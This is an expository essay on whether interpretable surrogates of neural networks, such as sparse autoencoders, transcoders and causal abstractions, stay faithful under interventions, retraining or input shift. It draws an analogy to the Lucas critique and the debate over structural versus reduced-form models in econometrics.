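# Do interpretable surrogates of a neural network stay faithful when the network or its inputs change?

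## What a surrogate of a network's internals is and how its fidelity is measured

A surrogate of a neural network is a simpler, readable model that researchers fit to imitate the network's internal activations, computation or outputs. A large language model turns text into predictions using billions of learned numbers, and almost none of them has a meaning a person could look up. Researchers therefore build a surrogate with fewer parts or more readable ones, study it, and apply their conclusions to the network.

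The use of surrogates predates language models. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe surrogates as interpretable models designed to copy another model's behaviour, and define "fidelity" as how well an explanation approximates the model it explains. For example, a short decision tree trained to reproduce a loan-scoring network's decisions is a surrogate, and fitting it requires only the network's inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers studying language models also fit surrogates to the computations between input and output.

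Researchers check how well a surrogate matches the network on a particular set of inputs, usually without changing the network. But they often want to know what the network will do after someone edits its activations or retrains it, or on inputs unlike any in that set. Economic forecasters have long faced the same problem when using models fitted under one policy to judge another.

### Activations, layers and features

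A language model first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which transforms each token's vector separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

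x(mid) = x + attention(x)

x(next) = x(mid) + MLP(x(mid))

Both parts add to the vector, so this vector, called the residual stream, is always the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier parts have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

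An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that researchers still study, this vector has 768 coordinates. The coordinates are seldom interpretable one by one, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, connects this to superposition, in which a network spreads each concept across many neurons because it must represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations. The working hypothesis is that an activation is roughly the sum of a few features, each present at some strength. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes the choice of basic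 unit as "hotly debated".

### Surrogates of activations

One crude way to simplify an activation is to discard most of its dimensions. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using small transformers trained to close nested brackets. They collected the vectors that determine where attention goes on 1,000 training sequences and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of these vectors' magnitude. They then projected every such vector onto the top few directions before the model computed its attention. With four dimensions, the simplified model's predictions agreed with the original's nearly 100% of the time on bracket structures that had appeared in training. The directions depend on the sample as well as the network, so a different 1,000 sequences could give a different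 surrogate of the same weights.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from a network's activations. For example, a linear probe for past tense learns a vector w and a number b such that, for an activation x, w·x + b is positive when the text is in the past tense. High accuracy shows that the activation contains this information, but not that the network uses it. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction to causal methods therefore uses probes as a first step, to suggest which part of a network might hold a quantity, and then tests the suggestion with an intervention.

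Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) keep all the dimensions and rewrite the activation in terms of learned features. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder adds the features back together:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the activation, z is the list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

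loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the second term penalises using many features, and the constant λ sets their relative weight. There are usually many more features than coordinates. For instance, the SAE in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) maps image activations with 768 coordinates to 8,192 features. A common variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries of z. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) mostly uses k = 64.

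### Surrogates of computation

A transcoder uses the same equations as an SAE, but it describes a step in the network's computation rather than the network's state at one point. Dunefsky and colleagues train it to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the squared term becomes ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖².

The change makes it possible to trace features through layers. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the strength depends on the input, since the dot product is fixed once training ends. Dunefsky and colleagues use fixed quantities like this to interpret features without looking at any text. The tokens most strongly connected to one GPT-2 feature were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature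 detects mainly Polish surnames. Interpreting a fixed weight this way amounts to making a claim about the MLP on every possible input, but the evidence for that claim is a fit to a finite sample of text.

Ameisen and colleagues extended the method to a whole model with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing all the MLPs with these features produces what they call a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, their largest version had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was made harder by including only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors also accumulate, because each layer of the replacement model operates on the imperfect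 output of the layers before it.

To study a single prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They record the reconstruction error at each point and add it back as a constant, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The local model reproduces the original network's activations and output exactly on that prompt.

### Ablation, steering and patching

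Several other surrogates and several measures of fidelity depend on interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains them using a small network written as a chain of equations, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂). An intervention changes one or more of these equations and leaves the others unchanged.

Ablation removes a component or feature, or replaces it with a neutral value such as zero or an average. Steering adds a direction to the activation, x + αd, or scales a feature up or down, to change the network's behaviour. Activation patching runs the network on two inputs and replaces part of the activation on one with the corresponding part from the other. Mueller and colleagues note that some researchers use "activation patching" for all three. One argument for patching in the narrow sense is that it only sets a component to values it would take on some real input, whereas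 zeroing and steering may set it to values that no real input produces.

### Circuits and causal abstractions

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a task. One much-studied task is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller and colleagues measure behaviour by m, the difference in logit between the answer to the original prompt and the answer to an altered one, and score the circuit by

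f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty))

where "empty" is the network with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone produces the full difference. Any such score belongs to a chosen task, metric and ablation value.

A causal abstraction replaces the network with a short algorithm. The algorithm has named variables, and researchers align each variable with some part of the network. If the alignment is right, interventions on the two give matching results. Take the hypothesis that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. In the algorithm, running 17 + 25 with the carry taken from 30 + 47, where there is none, gives 32 instead of 42. Patching the supposed carry features in the network in the same way should also yield 32. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of cases in which this works:

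IIA = (input pairs on which the patched network and the patched algorithm agree) / (all input pairs tested)

With the best layer and method that Mueller and colleagues tried, the carry variable reached 66% in Llama-3.1 8B, a model from Meta.

Finding the right part of the network is the hard step, since a variable in the algorithm need not correspond to individual neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes "p and q" from two inputs coded 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the neurons' sum exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. If the first neuron represented p, then running the network on (0, 1) and patching in that neuron's value from (1, 1) would switch p to true.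 But the neurons then hold 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false" where the algorithm gives "true". Every such test succeeds if the hidden vector is rotated back by 20 degrees before patching.

Distributed alignment search learns the rotation by gradient descent, with the network's weights frozen, until patching in the rotated coordinates has the effects that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% IIA this way on a small network trained to detect when two pairs of objects are either both matched or both unmatched.

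### Measuring the fidelity of a reconstruction

For SAEs and transcoders, the usual starting point is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation. Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than guessing the mean every time. Many papers report "variance explained", which is 1 − FVU.

FVU treats every direction in proportion to its variance, whether or not later layers use it. A second measure puts the reconstruction back into the network and records the damage. Cross-entropy (CE), the standard training loss of a language model, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a text. The measure is the change in that loss:

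ΔCE = CE(with x̂ in place of x) − CE(with x)

Some papers rescale the loss. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports the fraction of cross-entropy recovered, where 0 is the loss with the activation zeroed out and 1 is the original loss. This fraction can make a surrogate seem more faithful than it is. For example, if the original loss is 3, zeroing the activation raises it to 10, and the reconstruction gives 3.5, then the recovered fraction is 93%, even though an increase of 0.5 makes a language model seriously less capable.

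A small example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that four equally common inputs produce (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The rest of the network ignores the first coordinate and answers "yes" or "no". Its logit for "yes" is twice the second coordinate, and the sign is always right. An SAE fitted to these activations has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0). On (10, 1), the first feature has strength 10 and the reconstruction is (10, 0). The squared error is 1 on every input and the squared distance from the mean is 101, so FVU is 1/101 and the SAE explains 99% of the variance. With the original activations, the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.88, for a cross-entropy of 0.13. With the reconstructions, the logit is always 0 and the probability is 0.5, so cross-entropy rises to 0.69, the same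 as for random guessing.

Adding two features, pointing up and down, would fix this, but training may not produce them. On (10, 1), the four-feature SAE has no error and a penalty of 11λ, while the two-feature SAE has an error of 1 and a penalty of 10λ. When λ exceeds 1, the two-feature SAE therefore has the lower loss, even though it destroys the behaviour.

Delisle and Tan found the same imbalance in the middle layers of ten language models, where a few extremely large activation values cause one direction to carry between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Their SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

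Comprehensiveness asks whether the features that a surrogate ranks highest matter to the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined it for words: delete the words that supposedly explain a classification, and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, apply it to features and normalise it:

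nComp = (ℓ(all features) − ℓ(top m removed)) / |ℓ(all features) − ℓ(no features)|

where ℓ is the logit of the target token and m is 32. In the four-feature example, removing "up" on the input (10, 1) takes the logit from 2 to 0, for a score of 1. Removing "right", the most active feature by a factor of ten, scores 0. Scores above 1 are possible, because taking out the top features can push the logit below its value with no features at all. Lim and colleagues report 1.44 for one SAE on ordinary held-out text.

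The baseline ℓ(all features) is computed by running the network on the surrogate's reconstruction, so the measured effect of ablating a feature can include artefacts of that reconstruction. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs several times on the same model from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much damage ablating each one caused. In five of the ten models, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. Their explanation is that several features jointly reconstruct the dominant direction and their unwanted parts cancel, so ablating one feature breaks the cancellation. The ablation does cause the damage, but much of it depends on how that training run divided the reconstruction among the features.

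The measures differ in how much of the network's normal operation they disturb:

| Measure | What the test overwrites |
|---|---|
| FVU, probe accuracy | Nothing: the network runs normally on ordinary inputs |
| ΔCE, agreement of predictions | The activation, with the surrogate's estimate of that same activation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features, with zero |
| Circuit score | Everything outside the circuit, with an average or a value from another input |
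| IIA | The part aligned with a variable, with its value on another input |

ΔCE is hard to place in this scheme. It is technically an intervention, but a perfect reconstruction would change nothing, so ΔCE does not show whether an individual feature does what its label suggests. The measures in the bottom three rows do provide evidence about this, but only for the interventions tried. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this restriction explicit by defining an attribution as faithful only with respect to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance. It also requires that such altered states occurred during the network's training, a condition that zeroing a feature in an ordinary language model would often fail.

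### Same output, same steps, right answer

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate matches the network on a stated set of inputs and interventions. Mechanistic faithfulness is a stronger property, which requires the surrogate to reach its result by the same steps as the network. A local replacement model matches the network's output exactly on the prompt it was built for, but this is true by construction, whatever its features are, so the match is not evidence that the mechanisms agree. Ameisen and colleagues compare the model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. They test its mechanism by perturbing both it and the network and comparing the responses.

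They also give a case where the surrogate's steps may differ from the network's. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a surrogate with a separate transcoder for each layer shows a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating further Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this chain into features at layer 1. The shorter account is easier to read, but if the original network does amplify the signal layer by layer, that account is wrong about how the network works and is an unreliable basis for predicting the effect of an edit halfway up the chain.

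A surrogate's fidelity to a network is also distinct from its accuracy about the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate explained 92% of the variance in those predictions. Against actual costs, the network explained 87% of the variance, an ordinary linear regression 78%, and the surrogate only 67%. Some shortfall against the regression was expected, since least squares finds the best linear fit to the data it is given, and a linear surrogate can at most equal it on that data. But the 11-point gap is striking, because the surrogate matched the network closely and still kept none of its advantage over the regression.

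Eshbaugh trained on California house-price data from the middle 80% of incomes. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top tenth of incomes. The surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range but more accurately in the top tenth, because the network's own predictions had deteriorated there. A surrogate that corrects the network's mistakes fails as a means of understanding the network, even if it predicts prices better.

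### Four changes of regime

Researchers measure each of these scores under a particular regime, meaning the inputs, weights and edits to activations used to fit or test the surrogate. Four departures from this regime matter most in practice.

Editing the activations by ablation, steering or patching can put the network into states that it does not reach by itself. The weights may change, typically through further training, while the surrogate still describes the old network. The inputs may shift to another language, a later period or longer and more deeply nested text while the network stays the same. Someone may also search for inputs on which the surrogate and the network disagree. Average fidelity on ordinary text gives little protection against such a search, because the searcher needs only one failure, which may be far too rare to affect the average.

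## The Lucas critique: why fitted relationships can fail when policy changes

The Lucas critique is an argument in economics against using relationships fitted to past data to predict the effects of a new policy. People take the existing policy into account when they decide how much to spend, invest or produce. Under a new policy they will decide differently, so the old relationships between their decisions and the rest of the economy may no longer hold. The best-known version of the argument is in Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), but economists had worked on the wider problem since the 1930s.

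### Haavelmo on autonomy

In 1944, the economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the problem with the example of a car. Suppose someone drives it on a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each throttle position. The curve may be very accurate, and a driver could use it to hold a chosen speed. But it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may fail if any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are more dependable because they still describe some parts of the car when others change.

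Haavelmo called this property autonomy, a term he took from a 1938 paper by Ragnar Frisch. He imagined all the structures that an economy might realistically have. A relationship is more autonomous the larger the share of these structures in which it holds. A relationship with little autonomy can still last for decades if the changes that would break it don't occur.

His banking example shows how misleading such a relationship can be. In the model, prices rise when firms invest more than households save, and a higher interest rate narrows the gap between the two. Suppose that banks also have a habit of raising the interest rate whenever the gap is positive, to protect their liquidity. Then

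rate of change of prices = k × gap

rate of change of interest rate = c × gap

and dividing one by the other gives

rate of change of prices = (k/c) × rate of change of interest rate

While the banks follow their habit, this last equation fits perfectly and seems to show that raising the interest rate raises prices. But if the banks raised the rate for any other reason, they would narrow the gap and slow the rise in prices. Data collected while the banks follow their habit don't show this. Haavelmo pointed out that an equation of the same form could be autonomous in a different economy, so an economist has to use knowledge of how the economy works to choose between candidate equations.

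### Marschak and Hurwicz on structure

How much of that knowledge is necessary depends on the decision. Jacob Marschak made this point in 1953 using a monopolist that pays a tax on its product. If the tax rate has varied in the past, the government can fit a curve of output against the tax rate and use it to choose the next rate, without knowing the firm's costs or the demand for its product. If the rate has never changed, the government has no curve to fit and must work out the firm's response from demand and costs. For instance, suppose the firm can sell q units at a price of 100 − q, and each unit costs 20 to make. With a tax of t per unit, its profit is (80 − t − q)·q, which is highest at q = (80 − t)/2, so a tax of 10 would lead the firm to produce 35 units.

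Marschak belonged to the Cowles Commission. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, credits this research group with giving economics the notions of "structural" and "policy invariant" parameters. Leonid Hurwicz defined "structural" precisely in 1962. Under his definition, as Sims (2002) explains it in *Structural VAR's*, a model is structural if it lets us predict the effects of interventions of known types. The model must specify which of its parts an intervention changes, and it must accurately describe what happens next once those parts are changed.

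On this definition, a model is structural only relative to specified interventions. Haavelmo's speed curve is structural relative to moving the throttle on a flat road, but not to replacing the engine. Sims observes that economists now often use the word more loosely, for any model whose parameters have a behavioural meaning, such as a preference or a technology. Such a model can still fail Hurwicz's test.

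The models Hurwicz had in mind usually contained one block of equations for policy and another for the private sector. To evaluate a new policy, an economist replaced the policy block and kept the private-sector block unchanged. As Sims restates the Lucas critique, the parameters of policy also enter the private-sector equations, because people's expectations depend on them, so replacing only the policy block gives the wrong answer.

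### A worked example

Suppose that a firm supplies the government and has to hire workers one quarter ahead. Let x be this quarter's government orders, in millions of dollars above their normal level, and let y be the number of extra workers the firm hires. The firm's decision and the government's policy are

y = b × (expected next value of x)

x(next) = r·x + noise

where the noise averages zero. The number b describes the firm's technology, and r is the share of any rise in orders that the government carries over to the next quarter. A firm that understands the policy expects r·x, and therefore hires y = b·r·x.

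Take b = 2 and r = 0.9. An economist who regresses y on x gets a coefficient of 1.8. Now the government changes r to 0.3, so that a rise in orders mostly disappears after one quarter. The true coefficient becomes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the old regression is wrong by a factor of three. When orders are 100 million above normal:

| | r = 0.9 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the firm expects next quarter | 90 | 30 |
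| Workers it hires | 180 | 60 |
| Prediction from the old regression | 180 | 180 |
| Prediction from b = 2 and the current r | 180 | 60 |

More data from the old period would not help, since the regression already described that period exactly. Lucas says explicitly that his objection concerns the difference between the true structure before and after a policy change, not estimation errors.

In this example, the economist can recover b by estimating r = 0.9 from the history of orders alone, then dividing 1.8 by 0.9 to get 2. But this assumes that the firm's expectations match the government's actual behaviour, which the economist John Muth called "rational expectations". Suppose instead that the firm always expects next quarter's orders to equal this quarter's. Then b is 1.8, the same as the coefficient. When r falls to 0.3, the firm keeps hiring 180 workers, at least until it notices its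 mistake, and the old regression remains correct.

Both accounts fit the old data equally well but make completely different predictions about the new policy. Heckman calls this the identification problem, in which many models are consistent with the same data and a causal reading depends on the assumptions used to choose among them. The critique is therefore a reason to distrust the old regression, but the example alone cannot show that the regression will fail. That depends on whether the firm looks ahead and has learned about the change.

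Haavelmo raised a similar issue in a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. He suggested that the value of a parameter may carry over from one economic regime to the next, rather than the expected value of y for a given x. A respondent in the same volume found this unclear and asked what the right-hand side of an equation such as y = βx could be except the expected value of y given x. The hiring example is a counterexample, because the parameter b is 2 under both policies while the expected value of y at x = 100 falls from 180 to 60.

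### Re-optimisation, extrapolation and causation

The regression fails because the firm re-optimises. Its technology and goal are the same as before, but hiring 180 workers is no longer the best response to orders of 100 million. For the regression to fail in this way, the rule that generates the orders has to change. If the government had kept r at 0.9 and an unusually large shock had raised orders to 200 million, the firm would have hired 360 workers, as the regression predicts.

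Extrapolating a badly chosen curve is a different mistake. Suppose y equals x², and an economist fits a straight line to data with x spread evenly between 0 and 2. The best line is about y = 2x − 0.67, which is reasonable within that range, but at x = 10 it gives about 19 when the true value is 100. The relationship between x and y has not changed, and data from a wider range would fix the problem. In the hiring example, by contrast, the regression fails at x = 100 even if the old data contained hundreds of quarters with orders at that level.

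The regression also captures a real causal effect. Suppose that under the old policy the government added random amounts to its orders in some quarters and let these additions fade at the usual rate. Hiring would rise by 1.8 workers per extra million, and this sound randomised experiment would correctly show that orders cause hiring. Its result would still be wrong by a factor of three after the change in r, because the size of the effect depends on the policy.

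Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Causality and Econometrics*, explain autonomy as the stability of an equation's coefficients when its inputs change, and add that a stable relationship need not be causal. Reversing a causal relationship can give another that is stable but has the direction wrong. For example, a thermometer's reading reliably indicates a room's temperature, but forcing the reading up does not warm the room.

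Haavelmo's point applies more broadly than Lucas's. The car has no expectations, and in the banking example only the banks' habit changes, while firms and households respond to interest rates in the same way throughout. Lucas's critique adds a reason to expect low autonomy wherever people plan ahead, even in equations that correctly describe cause and effect under the current policy.

### Consumption, investment and inflation

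Lucas works through three standard parts of the economic models of his time, beginning with consumption. He uses a theory due to Milton Friedman and Muth, in which people spend a share k of their permanent income, meaning the steady income that would be worth as much as the one they expect. They estimate it from their current and past income, which leads to the equation

c = k(1 − β)·y + kβ(1 − λ)·(y + λ·y₋₁ + λ²·y₋₂ + …)

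Here c is consumption apart from random variation, y is current income, y₋₁ is income one period earlier, and β is the weight people give to income one period ahead. The number λ is higher when changes in income tend to be temporary, because past income is then more useful for predicting future income.

An economist could fit this equation to a consumer's behaviour very well. If the government then announces a permanent supplement of $100 per period, the consumer, knowing it is permanent, immediately spends 100k more. The equation treats the first payment like any other rise in income, part of which will probably fade, so it predicts a rise of only 100k(1 − βλ). With β = 0.95 and λ = 0.6, that is 43% of the true effect. The prediction approaches the true effect as more payments arrive. For a supplement that grows exponentially, however, the ratio of predicted to actual effect settles at a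 value that may be above or below one.

The investment case concerns a tax credit for firms that buy new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such policies with a method that treated every tax change as permanent. But governments often intend a credit to be temporary, so that firms bring their purchases forward. Lucas supposes that a credit now in force will continue next year with probability p, and that a credit not in force will begin next year with probability q. If firms know these probabilities, switching the credit on raises the amount of capital they want in proportion to

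1 + i + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where i is the annual cost of capital and δ is the rate at which equipment wears out. He takes i = 0.14 and δ = 0.15. For a credit that firms rarely expect but that lasts for ever once it begins, p is near 1 and q near 0, and the expression is 0.29. For a credit that lasts one year and returns after five years on average, p = 0 and q = 0.2, and it is 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. In the extreme case of a credit that comes often and never lasts, the ratio is about 7.

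A firm facing a permanent credit can get the same discount next year, so it has little reason to hurry. If the credit is about to end, a firm that waits loses the whole discount. Lucas acknowledges that the ratio depends on his assumption that firms adjust fully within a year, and that a more realistic delay would probably reduce it. He still concludes that the stimulus could be several times what Hall and Jorgenson estimated. In this case policy may be much stronger than the models predict, so the critique does not imply that policy is generally weaker.

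The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Lucas models output instead of unemployment. Sellers in many separate markets see the price of their own good, but not the general price level. When their price rises, they cannot tell whether demand has shifted towards their good, which makes extra production worthwhile, or whether all prices have risen, which does not. They respond partially, and across the whole economy this gives

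output above trend = a × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that a is 0.5, and that inflation has averaged 2% for so long that everyone expects 2%. In the data, a year with 4% inflation has output 1% above trend, and this trade-off looks stable. A government that relied on it might raise inflation permanently to 6%, expecting output 2% above trend. Once people expect 6%, output returns to trend.

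The slope can change too. In the model, a is proportional to τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expect. If the two start equal and a more erratic policy triples σ², a falls by half, because sellers have learned that most price rises are general and respond less to each one.

### The large forecasting models

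Economists at the time relied heavily on large systems of equations fitted to national statistics. According to Lucas, the 1955 version of the Klein–Goldberger model of the United States was the first such system to include a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and every forecasting model in use when he wrote had kept it with little change. Economists had used most of the major models to test the claim that permanently higher inflation leaves average unemployment unchanged, and every simulation contradicted it. Lucas considered these tests irrelevant because the simulations did not account properly for how expectations would change.

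He also objected to how economists built the models. They used theory to choose a form for each equation separately, such as those for consumption, investment or wages, and the behaviour of the whole economy was whatever the equations produced together. He said the ambitious but "ill-fated" Brookings model was probably the ultimate expression of this approach.

Lucas repeatedly praised the models' short-term forecasts, but he argued that forecasters did not behave as if their equations were stable. They rarely used data from before 1947, they often re-estimated their equations, and after a run of errors in one direction they shifted an equation's intercept to compensate. Forecasts from the Wharton model with such adjustments were better than those from its published equations.

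To describe this practice, he borrowed a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which the parameters drift at random:

θ(next) = θ + random change

With this kind of drift, a forecast for the next quarter can be accurate even though uncertainty about the distant future grows without limit. Accurate short-term forecasts are therefore not evidence that a model can predict the long-run effects of a policy. The forecasters' habit of adjusting their equations is weaker evidence for the critique itself, because they would also need to adjust equations that were wrong from the start. Lucas also grants that some drift has other causes, such as new technology.

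Lucas instead proposes treating a policy as a rule rather than a list of future decisions, and studying how people's behaviour changes with the rule. In the hiring example, this means estimating how the coefficient b·r depends on r. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* applies a similar idea to existing models, including the FRB-MIT-Penn model, by simulating different rates of money growth while letting expectations respond to them.

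This approach requires people to understand the new rule. If a government changes policy through a series of unannounced decisions, people may learn of the change only gradually, and Lucas sees no hope of predicting their responses with any model. For example, to measure the effect of the 1962 investment tax credit accurately, an economist would have to know what rule firms believed the government was following. Lucas thought this might be impossible to infer because the policy was so new. Other economists later disputed how often such problems matter in practice.

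## The reduced-form reply and the record in economics

A reduced form is a relationship fitted to observed quantities, with no claim that it will still hold if the process that produced them changes. Under a strict reading of the Lucas critique, economists have no reason to trust a reduced form when they advise on a new policy. Many still use them, partly because meeting that strict standard requires more knowledge than most decisions do.

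### Marschak's maxim

Marschak's example of a taxed monopolist already contained this defence, since a government can predict the monopolist's output from past tax changes alone. Heckman later gave the name "Marschak's maxim" to the general principle that an economist needs to estimate only the combinations of structural parameters that the policy question requires.

If the firm can sell q units at a price of A − q and each costs C to make, a tax of t per unit leads it to produce

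q = (A − C − t)/2

A line fitted to past taxes and outputs gives A − C, but not A or C separately. A firm with A = 100 and C = 20 produces as much at every tax rate as one with A = 130 and C = 50, so a government choosing a tax can ignore the difference. The difference matters if a new process halves the firm's unit cost, because output would rise by 5 units in the first case and by 12.5 in the second. Data on taxes and outputs alone can't show which case applies.

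### Policy within historical experience

Lucas's argument concerns changes in the rule a government follows. Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, acknowledged that among academics the argument had "discredited" the usual way of comparing policies, but he thought the reaction excessive. According to Brainard and Perry (1982), in their *Editors' Summary* of the journal issue, Sims accepted the critique in principle and called it "a cautionary footnote" to econometric policy analysis.

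He argued that true changes in policy rules are rare. Policy in a democracy comes from bargaining among many people, so nobody can promise that a new rule will last. The public also knows that policymakers gain from announcing a rule and may later gain from abandoning it. Even sincere policymakers change course slowly, as evidence accumulates. People's expectations should therefore adjust even more slowly, and the relationships between policy and the economy should change gradually.

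For his proposed method, Sims fitted a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the past values of all of them, to six quarterly US series, including the money supply, prices, output and interest rates. He let the coefficients drift over time. The method treats a policy action as just an unusual disturbance to one of the equations. Sims then took the Reagan administration's forecast for 1982 to 1984 and calculated the most likely set of disturbances that would produce it. These disturbances repeatedly pushed output above its historical pattern, so he judged the forecast too optimistic.

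The calculation also gives a rough measure of how far a plan lies from past experience. The fitted equations can probably handle a plan that needs only ordinary disturbances. If a plan needs a long run of large disturbances, the equations are a poor guide to what will happen, though they still show that the plan is unusual. Sims granted that the rational-expectations approach might be useful for the long-run effects of moving from one fixed rule to another.

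In a later essay, *Monetary Policy Models*, he recalled that many economists had taken the critique to mean that the month-to-month choice of monetary policy was trivial or irrelevant. Keynesian economists resisted this conclusion throughout the 1970s and 1980s. They asked how much the problem mattered in actual forecasting, a response that Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues describe as pragmatic in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*.

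### Research design and sufficient statistics

A second defence came from labour and public economics. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in 2010 that empirical economics had become more credible because researchers had started to take research design seriously, using randomised trials and natural experiments in which chance or an administrative rule decides who receives a treatment. If a lottery decides which children get a place in a smaller class, the difference in later test scores between the children who won a place and those who didn't measures the effect of class size, and the researcher doesn't need a theory of how parents choose schools. Angrist and Pischke answered the objection that such a result holds only where the study took place by saying that economists should run more studies in more places.

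A reduced-form study measures the effect of a change that has already happened. In *Sufficient Statistics for Welfare Analysis*, Chetty (2009) wanted to use such studies to predict effects on welfare as well. He showed that for many policies these effects depend on a small number of measurable responses, whatever the deeper parameters behind them.

The classic case is a tax of t on each unit of a good, where production costs are constant and the government returns the revenue to taxpayers. Raising the tax slightly changes total welfare by

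dW/dt = t × dq/dt

The buyer who drops out valued the good at t more than it cost to make, and that surplus is lost. If the tax is 10 and a further unit of tax reduces sales by 0.5, welfare falls by 5. The economist can measure the response of sales to the tax, dq/dt, with an experiment and needs to know nothing else about buyers' tastes.

However, the formula is exact only for small changes. To evaluate a rise from 10 to 40, the economist has to add up t × dq/dt over every rate in between, and evidence at a tax of 10 doesn't determine dq/dt at higher rates. If sales keep falling by 0.5 per unit of tax, the loss is 375. If the response drops to 0.1 once the tax passes 20, because only devoted buyers remain, the loss is 135.

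Kleven (2021), in *Sufficient Statistics Revisited*, makes a general objection of this kind. Economists can write such formulas under very general conditions, but then they have to estimate far more quantities. The versions they can estimate in practice rely on simplifying assumptions, and Kleven concludes that they "are in fact structural approaches". In the tax example, a constant response of 0.5 is an assumption about the shape of demand.

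### The structural side's answer

Heckman separates three tasks: measuring what a past programme did where it ran, predicting what it would do somewhere else, and predicting the effects of a programme that nobody has tried. Good research design can accomplish the first with few assumptions. The third task offers no treated people to study, so the economist has to know what will stay the same when the programme begins. Todd and Wolpin (2023) call this third task ex ante evaluation and trace the need for invariance back to Marschak and Lucas.

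Keane argues in *Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics* that all econometric work depends heavily on assumptions made in advance, so experimenters don't make fewer of them. For instance, an official who uses a trial in one city to justify a national job-training scheme assumes that the effect won't change when many more trained workers are looking for the same jobs. A structural model would have to include an equation for this, which critics could attack.

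This is a fair point about predictions, but it doesn't show that any particular structural model is right. An explicit assumption can still be false, and a model with many assumptions can fail in many ways. Whether structural models hold up better than reduced forms when policy changes is an empirical question.

### Looking for the critique in data

To test the critique, an economist first needs evidence that policy changed, and then checks whether the fitted relationship changed with it. Econometricians call a variable super exogenous for an equation if the equation's coefficients stay the same when the process generating that variable changes. In the hiring example, if the coefficient had stayed at 1.8 after the government changed its rule, that would have been evidence against the critique for that firm.

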